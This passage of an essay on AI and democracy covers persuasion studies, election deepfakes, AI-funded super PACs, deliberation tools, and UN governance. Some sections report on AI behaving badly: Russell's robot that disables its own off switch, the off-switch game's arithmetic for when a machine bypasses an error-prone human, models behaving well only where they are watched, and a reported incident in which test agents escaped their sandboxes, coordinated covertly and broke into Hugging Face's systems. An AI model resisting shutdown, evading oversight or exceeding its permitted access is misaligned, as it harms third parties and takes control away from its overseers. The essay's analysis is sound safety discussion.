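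People are harder to persuade once they suspect bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an American experiment in which the strongest warning that ChatGPT might be politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. But such warnings need evidence, and outsiders would find a slight bias hard to prove. An unfounded warning could also stop people from believing a chatbot that was right.

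### Fakes at election time

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Countries with about half the world's people were due to hold elections that year, and many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures of real people) to swing some of them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 deepfakes from the year's elections. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

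In a more serious case in October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won with 63 per cent of the vote. She was already far ahead, and anyone who checked a real news site could see that she was still running. A fake recording of a private conversation, released the night before a close vote, would be much harder to refute in time.

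Established parties use the technology too. The same month, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, talking about the government shutdown. Schumer had said the words to a reporter, but no one had filmed him saying them. A small label disclosed the use of AI, but viewers who missed it would have had a false impression of how he spoke.

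Hackenburg and colleagues write that by 2026 campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to exchange text messages with voters. There is little sign that AI fakes decided the American midterms that November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute the Democrats' victory to national conditions strongly unfavourable to the Republicans and to candidates who used voters' unease about data centres. A fake could still have mattered in a close local race.

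Deepfakes may do more harm by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence. In a study published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such excuses on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians gained support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not when it was a video. The experiments took place before people could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so video may now be less effective at countering false denials.

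### AI money in the midterms

American law lets groups called super PACs raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks funded largely by people and companies in AI took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter rules, and its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

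Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

The side with more AI money could evidently lose an individual race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, although Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

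The networks also became more cautious as AI grew less popular. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Open support from the AI industry could therefore lose a candidate votes.

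Elon Musk spent over $445 million, much more than both networks combined. He runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and counting him as an AI donor would make the total nearly five times as large. But he has many other political interests, and about half of the money went to Texas, where Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races (Miller and colleagues).

Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. A state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and nobody would count that as a victory for Leading the Future. However, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, were elected to Congress with Public First's help, so legislators have also seen that supporting regulation can help a political career.

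Gordon-Levitt has urged voters to reject candidates who take AI companies' money, but not all of that money comes from opponents of regulation. A voter who applied his advice to super PACs would have to reject Wiener, whose California law requires developers to publish safety plans, much like the Utah bill Gordon-Levitt supported. Candidates also cannot legally stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf. Still, his advice guards against a real danger. A company that helps elect its own regulators may get rules that favor it over its competitors, and this applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI's president.

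### Handing decisions to machines

In November 2026, AI executives publicly argued over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding in people.

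Amodei's rivals had already publicly supported human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

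Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up governing themselves. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He accused Axios of confusing government by AI with AI that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also dismissed his rivals' slogans as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because their companies were automating the same kinds of work (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

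All three men therefore say they oppose government by AI. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and it fits his remark about life-critical cases if he was thinking of something like self-driving cars. It fits the economy his essay describes less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered that economy only as one possibility, however.

The distinction is also hard to maintain inside a government, because much of governing consists of separate tasks. Officials decide who gets a disability payment, which factories to inspect and which families to investigate for fraud. A parliament could keep its formal powers while AI made all these decisions. The Dutch tax authority used much simpler software to help choose which parents to investigate over childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay money they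 did not have. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021.

Accountability worked in that case, though very late, because people could still find out what had gone wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (Castro). A minister who couldn't follow an AI system's reasoning could still sign its decisions, and voters could still remove the minister, but neither would have much control over the decisions. Nobody would have to favour a handover for this to happen, as long as each department found that the machine was usually right and that checking it was expensive.

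### AI that helps people agree

AI can also help people govern themselves. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

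Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The successful statements respected the majority's position but also included dissenters' objections. But the system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. Its designers also had to be trustworthy, because a model that can predict which wording people will accept could help someone steer them towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

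Some researchers would give AI a larger role. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* used Brazilians' views on policies from the 2022 presidential campaign to build "digital twins", models that predict what a particular voter would choose. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives in American elections and in a city's vote on local projects, and found that fair ways of counting votes made the results less sensitive to the AI's biases. A twin could speak for someone who has no time to study 50 proposals, but that person might have changed his mind if he had read them or argued about them with a neighbour. Tessler's system leaves that work to the participants, so it better addresses the fear of delegation.

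Taiwan has the most practical experience. In 2015, under a project called vTaiwan, the public used software called Polis to debate how to regulate Uber. People posted short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply, which prevented quarrels. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that had support in every group. The government based much of its regulation on the points of agreement, such as requiring insurance and proper licences.

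Audrey Tang, whose ideas Gordon-Levitt drew on in the debate over Section 230, helped develop this approach and later oversaw a newer version as Taiwan's digital minister. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about online scams, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. It selected 447 of those who volunteered, and they discussed the problem online in small groups with an automated moderator. Parliament passed a law that year requiring platforms to do more to verify their advertisers. Officials don't have to follow the results of such exercises, though, and the exercises have not ended Taiwan's bitter party politics. In 2025 campaigners tried to remove about 30 opposition legislators through recall votes, all of which failed.

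Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's evidence point by point. In *Science* in 2024, they reported that belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims as true. Waldron reports that in a later study, AI's arguments still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on trusting a machine more than a person. But Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so its effect on beliefs depends greatly on who writes its instructions.

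### Declines that began before AI

No one has measured the effect of chatbots, deepfakes or AI money on the health of a whole democracy. The persuasion experiments measured opinions and small actions among people who had agreed to take part. Any harm from biased assistants, or from officials who can't check a machine's reasoning, would build up over years, and researchers have barely begun to look for it.

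The decline that worries Gordon-Levitt also began before today's AI. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, had recorded 17 consecutive years of decline by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. In Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, elected leaders had already weakened the courts, the press and the opposition by older methods, such as appointing loyal judges and pressuring newspaper owners.

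Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined so much. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that the best-known ratings rely heavily on experts' judgement, and that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline over the previous decade. Their measures could miss a government that wins honestly after years of bullying the press, but they are a reason for caution about the size of the decline.

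Gordon-Levitt could reply that AI was involved before chatbots were, because social media companies use learning algorithms to choose what people see. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of those algorithms with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. For three months, they gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but became no less polarised than other users. The experiment was short and everyone else still had the usual feed, so it can't show what a decade of such algorithms has done to a whole country. But it suggests that changing the algorithm would not quickly undo the damage Gordon-Levitt blames on it.

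## Should we worry about the builders rather than the AI?

People at technology companies chose what those algorithms would reward, and people at AI companies make similar choices about chatbots. Gordon-Levitt therefore has good reason to tell viewers to be concerned about the people building AI instead of being scared of an AI. He said the fear that AI could exterminate humanity has "real validity" but wasn't what really worried him. The two researchers he recommends, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, worry about it a great deal. Both also criticise the companies harshly, but Russell's best-known argument explains how a well-meaning company could build a machine that nobody can stop.

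### Russell's coffee robot

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticises the usual way of designing intelligent machines, which is to give them a fixed objective and let them find the best way to achieve it. People rarely manage to state everything they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. A more capable machine would make such a mistake worse because it would be better at achieving the wrong objective.

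An AI might disable its own off switch, the obvious safeguard, even without a fear of death. In a set of lecture slides, Russell gives the reasoning for a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee: it must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it's dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued that machines will have no urge to preserve themselves unless people build one in. Russell's argument holds even if LeCun is right, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any objective.

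The robot is a program that compares possible actions and picks the one with the highest score, which is nothing like the "magical fictitious character" that Gordon-Levitt says films have taught people to expect. All its information could come from human data. Even if he is right that AI is "us", the off switch might still not work.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure of their objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person probably has information the machine lacks.

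In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when that reason is strong enough. In their game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the machine is an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to her.

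| Choice | If the booking is worth +40 | If the booking is worth −60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | −60 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Alice, who knows its worth | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Alice approves the booking if it is good for her and refuses it if it is bad, so asking her is worth half of 40, or 20. The machine does best by leaving her in charge. Alice and the hotel come from Russell's book, where the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains that asking is better there too, worth an average of 18 compared with 10 for booking without asking.

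### When the person makes mistakes

The result weakens if Alice can be wrong. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the booking is good or bad. Asking her is then worth

½ × (1 − e) × 40 + ½ × e × (−60) = 20 − 50e.

If Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 15. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth nothing, and if she errs more often than that, the machine would do better to switch itself off. That would annoy Alice, but it would be safe.

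Alice's mistakes are more dangerous when the action looks good on average, because the machine then has more reason to bypass her. If the booking is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 30 − 50e, where e is her error rate. The machine therefore does better to bypass her if she errs more than 40 per cent of the time. If it assigns a 95 per cent probability to +60, booking at once is worth 55 and asking is worth 57 − 59e, so it would bypass her if she erred more than about once in 30 decisions. If it assigned a probability of 100 per cent, it would bypass anyone who ever made a mistake.

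Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But every adult might be like a toddler compared with a superintelligent machine, so the same argument could be used to keep the switch from adults too.

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that Alice approves an action worth U at σ(U/β). Here σ is the function developers use to train reward models, and a higher β means a more error-prone person. With β = 20 in the first example, Alice would approve a good booking 88 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent, and asking her would still be worth about 16.

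The philosopher Sven Neth has further doubts. A cautious machine that gave extra weight to the worst outcome might do better, by its own standard, not to ask, because it could mistake a yes for a no. It also couldn't be certain of drawing the right conclusion from the answer, since updating beliefs exactly can take an impractical amount of computation. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The off-switch game therefore describes ChatGPT poorly. It applies better to machines that pursue goals over long periods, which AI companies are trying to build.

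*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies another version of the game, in which the machine has to estimate what a person wants from what she communicates. If she sometimes errs, the machine will leave the switch alone only if its estimate allows for uncertainty. The paper concludes that developers should avoid methods that produce a single confident answer about what people want.

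The mathematics also partly supports Gordon-Levitt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a designer can make a machine easier to correct by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. In the 95 per cent example, asking gains only 2 points even if Alice never errs, so it isn't worthwhile if the interruption sets her back by more than that. A company whose customers want their tasks finished has a commercial reason to sell the more confident machine.

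Russell also shares Gordon-Levitt's worry about manipulation. In the book, he warns that social media algorithms built to maximise engagement have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. An off switch is little use against that, because people who have come to like what the algorithms give them won't press it.

### Estimates of extinction

TheWrap set Gordon-Levitt's answer beside a warning from Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. When he resigned in September 2026, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Hubinger considers the risk from present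 models low. He worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, and said Anthropic has no plan for aligning it.

Russell often cites the industry's own estimates. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he says company chiefs put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if they succeed in building superintelligence. In February he said engineers at leading companies had privately told him 60 or 70 per cent. He compared these figures with the limit for European nuclear power stations, which have to keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, and concluded that the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" (Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026)).

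His arithmetic is off. Even 70 per cent is 7 million times one in 10 million, and the nuclear limit is for a single year, whereas the AI estimates cover a decade or more. Over ten years, 70 per cent would be about 700,000 times the limit. That would still be an appalling risk if the estimates were reliable, but there are no past cases to check them against, and some are second-hand. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel as Russell, also takes the risks seriously but does not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

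Gordon-Levitt's ranking of his worries depends on how likely he thinks extinction is, which he has not said. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and even a one in a thousand chance means 8 million. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure would find it hard to worry more about a decline in empathy. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion could easily share Gordon-Levitt's priorities, but would probably not say that the fear had "real validity".

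The two kinds of worry also overlap. Russell told NDTV that people could lose control quickly, if machines treated them as a threat, or slowly, by handing over more and more work until they lacked the skills to take it back. The slow version resembles what Gordon-Levitt calls "a lot more complicated and a lot more boring".

### Bengio's appeal to the builders

Bengio did much of the early research behind today's AI and regrets not having seen the dangers sooner. On 8 October 2026, a week after he briefed the UN Security Council alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, he published an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He wrote that the companies' safety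 work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

He was careful not to condemn those who stay, acknowledging that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He was harder on the chief executives, who often talk about the danger but have "not done enough to address it". The following week he and Hinton joined a call by 400 scientists for an international AI regulator (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

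Bengio's warnings resemble Gordon-Levitt's, but he worries about both the builders and the AI. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that intelligence can serve the terrible goals of people or of "the AI itself". He wants companies to stop developing more capable systems. Even if researchers solved alignment, he said, people might still use superintelligent AI against one another to gain wealth and power.

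In February 2026 Bengio came closer to Gordon-Levitt's emphasis, complaining that the media and the public pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to preserve monopolies and how politicians could use it to keep power (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). By September, though, he was describing AI agents acting autonomously as the central threat.

Bengio also has an interest in where researchers work, because he is recruiting. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million. His interest doesn't make his advice wrong, but following it could backfire. If everyone who worries about safety left Anthropic and OpenAI, the next models would be built by the people least concerned about it.

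Whether they should stay depends on how much they can change from the inside, and OpenAI's recent actions give evidence for both answers. In September, it shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). On 9 October, the day after Bengio's letter, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers.

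### Who controls the companies?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed that and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports both accounts.

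The published accounts don't settle who is right. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, those messages did harm even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire the researchers. Outsiders rely on employees to tell them what a model can do before its release, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less.

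Anthropic's share sale shows how few people can hold the deciding vote. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), a trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

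Bengio lists shareholders among the pressures on AI companies, but Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders. That could protect safety, because the founders could delay a dangerous model even if investors wanted it released. It also means the public has to rely on seven people and a trust that it did not choose. The founders still need investors' money to pay for computing, so investors can put pressure on them without a vote. Gordon-Levitt has a strong point here, because it matters a great deal who these people are and what they want.

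Competition limits what the builders can do alone. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, a write-up of a podcast conversation with Russell, that the chief executives are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so a company would keep racing even if its rivals stopped. If Amodei and Hassabis mean what they say, their problem is easier, because they would be content to stop together and need a way to be sure that nobody is cheating.

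Russell also told Gilman that a chief executive he would not name expects governments to do nothing until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considers that the best available outcome. Coxon described a similar fatalism at Anthropic, where he said people understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly. He objected that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its internal messaging service.

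### The monster as an excuse

Christopher Nolan, who directed Gordon-Levitt in *Inception* and is president of the Directors Guild of America, has made a similar point about responsibility. According to TheWrap, he said on a podcast that companies want to portray AI as "this Frankenstein's monster" that could get out of control and change the world without the companies being accountable for it.

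The heads of AI companies have encouraged talk of catastrophe. In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Bengio also signed it (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the companies' products are powerful.

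Russell rejects this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He points out that Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that Alan Turing expected machines to take control in 1951, when there were no technology shares to promote. He also says more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies have signed a letter about the risk. Russell's reply is a fairly good answer to the charge of hype, although a sincere belief can also be good for business. It doesn't address Nolan's point, which was about blame.

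But warning that AI could escape control does little to excuse the people who build it. Courts usually treat a company more harshly if it foresaw a danger and went ahead than if it could not have known. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature escapes its maker's control, and Frankenstein is still to blame for making and abandoning it. Nolan and Gordon-Levitt can hold AI's builders responsible and still accept that AI could be dangerous.

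Gordon-Levitt's advice not to be scared of an AI denies, or comes close to denying, that the AI itself could be dangerous. AI systems have sometimes done things that nobody at the companies that built them intended, including breaking into another organisation's systems, so good intentions may not be enough (The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). Replacing a greedy chief executive with a well-meaning one would not solve that problem, although the new one might be more willing to wait for a solution.

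Bengio told CBS News that companies train AI as if they were rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. He hopes to train systems that behave like drivers who believe God is always watching. A company with the best motives could put detectors everywhere it could think of and still misjudge how its model behaves elsewhere.

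Russell wants AI companies to have to demonstrate that their systems are safe before they can proceed, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers. When Amodei called for companies to slow down, Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. Russell's rule would put the burden of proof on the builders, but they would have to prove that the AI itself is safe. Aviation regulators likewise look into how a manufacturer is run, but they also check whether the plane is safe to fly.

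### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gordon-Levitt objected to reducing his concerns to "one sound bite of fear". Many critics of AI companies go further and say that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

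In three online experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

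This is good evidence that fear of one danger does not make people worry less about the other, at least in the short run. Attention is scarcer in a parliament or a newspaper. If a committee has only one afternoon for AI and spends it on extinction, it has no time left for chatbots and children, even if every member cares about both. The experiments could not measure this effect on institutions, or the effect of hearing such warnings for years.

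Still, Gordon-Levitt probably has less to fear from the sound bite than he thinks. His priorities are also closer to the public's than Russell's are. People already worry more about present harms, so they may not need much persuading to share his concerns, but they may need someone to explain why the writers on his reading list are so alarmed about the future.

### The call to halt superintelligence

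In October 2025 Gordon-Levitt signed a call, based partly on that alarm, to halt the development of superintelligence, along with Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune (2025)). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures, according to its website. The institute's press release confirms that he was an initial signatory and includes comments from him, Russell and Bengio (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

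His signature is consistent with the interview. The statement's introduction lists several dangers, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to extinction, so people can sign it without agreeing on which is worst. Russell's comment was about extinction. Bengio wrote about misaligned AI and malicious use, and wanted the public to have more say. Gordon-Levitt did not mention extinction. He asked whether AI needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and earn a fortune from advertising, and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. In a video about the petition, he added that such a product would undermine democracy and lead to authoritarianism (TheWrap).

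The statement uses "superintelligence" differently, to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system might never chat with a child or show an advertisement. Today's companion apps are far from superintelligent, so the prohibition would leave them on sale. Gordon-Levitt signed a demand that would do little about the harms he described, unless the companies are right that the same research leads to both companion apps and superintelligence.

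The word "controllably" is also hard to reconcile with his advice not to be scared of an AI. If the builders were the only danger, AI that its owners could fully control would be no safer for everyone else, and might be less safe. Requiring control makes sense only if the machine could do something its owners do not want. In the same video, he said companies should wait until "we can prove it's safe". That standard is stricter than a scientific consensus, and Russell's theory cannot yet meet it, because its guarantee that a machine will defer to people assumes that those people know what is good for them.

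## Can the UN make AI companies follow rules?

Both a ban on superintelligence and the milder rules Gordon-Levitt has asked for would need someone to enforce them. He told the Times that he didn't know how the UN could make Silicon Valley's companies obey, but that a framework would be worth starting on even if it took seven years. Tom's Guide quotes him explaining that "seven years from now, we'll be glad that we started now."

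His admission was fair, because the UN can hardly ever order a company to do anything. Governments can, and the UN is one place where they can agree to impose the same rules.

### What the UN can order

All 193 member states have a vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions are only recommendations, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. A government can vote for a resolution on AI and then ignore it without breaking any law.

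A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, usually by ratifying it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Most treaties put duties on countries rather than companies, so each country then has to pass its own laws to bind companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can bind companies through national law. A state that joins must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce chemical weapons, and must declare the plants that handle certain substances. Inspectors from an organisation in The Hague then visit some of those plants, including private ones. American chemical companies must let them in under a law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty. An AI treaty could work similarly, with inspectors visiting data centres instead of chemical plants.

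The UN Security Council has more power than the General Assembly, because it can make decisions that every member state must carry out. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required all countries to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council moved quickly in 2001 because the United States wanted it to. A decision needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto it.

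### The UN's AI bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres first warned the General Assembly about AI in 2017, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Annalena Baerbock (2025) called it the world's first common agreement on how to govern AI. The Compact is part of the Pact for the Future, which Just Security (2024) describes as non-binding.

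The Compact's main practical result has been two bodies it proposed: a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a yearly meeting where governments and others could coordinate their policies. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, found that AI was advancing rapidly, especially in reasoning, coding and science. The report listed risks ranging from misinformation and cyberattacks to superintelligence that people might struggle to control. According to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*,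 the report also warned of harm to users' mental health, which is one of Gordon-Levitt's concerns.

The Panel also publishes short briefs, including one on an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes, the closed-off computer systems meant to contain them. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents (Asharq Al-Awsat, *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*).

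The yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In Geneva he asked governments to adopt an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies would release an AI system that children can use only if it had child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would not let their systems make sexual images of children, and a chatbot talking to a distressed child would have to stop and connect the child to a person who could help.

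The pledge is close to what Gordon-Levitt has campaigned for, and stricter in some ways than the American companion-chatbot laws. But a company that ignored it would face no penalty unless a government wrote the pledge into law. More than 20 countries also backed a network to help poorer countries build AI skills. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

Two years after the Compact, the UN had produced a preliminary report and some briefs, and had held one meeting. That is slow, but the Panel has already been of some use, because ambassadors discussing the Hugging Face break-in had an assessment from scientists whom OpenAI had not chosen.

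### September 2026 in New York

The UN debate became much more urgent in September. Amodei had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk had also said development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea. On 16 September Guterres told reporters that voluntary pauses would not work if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

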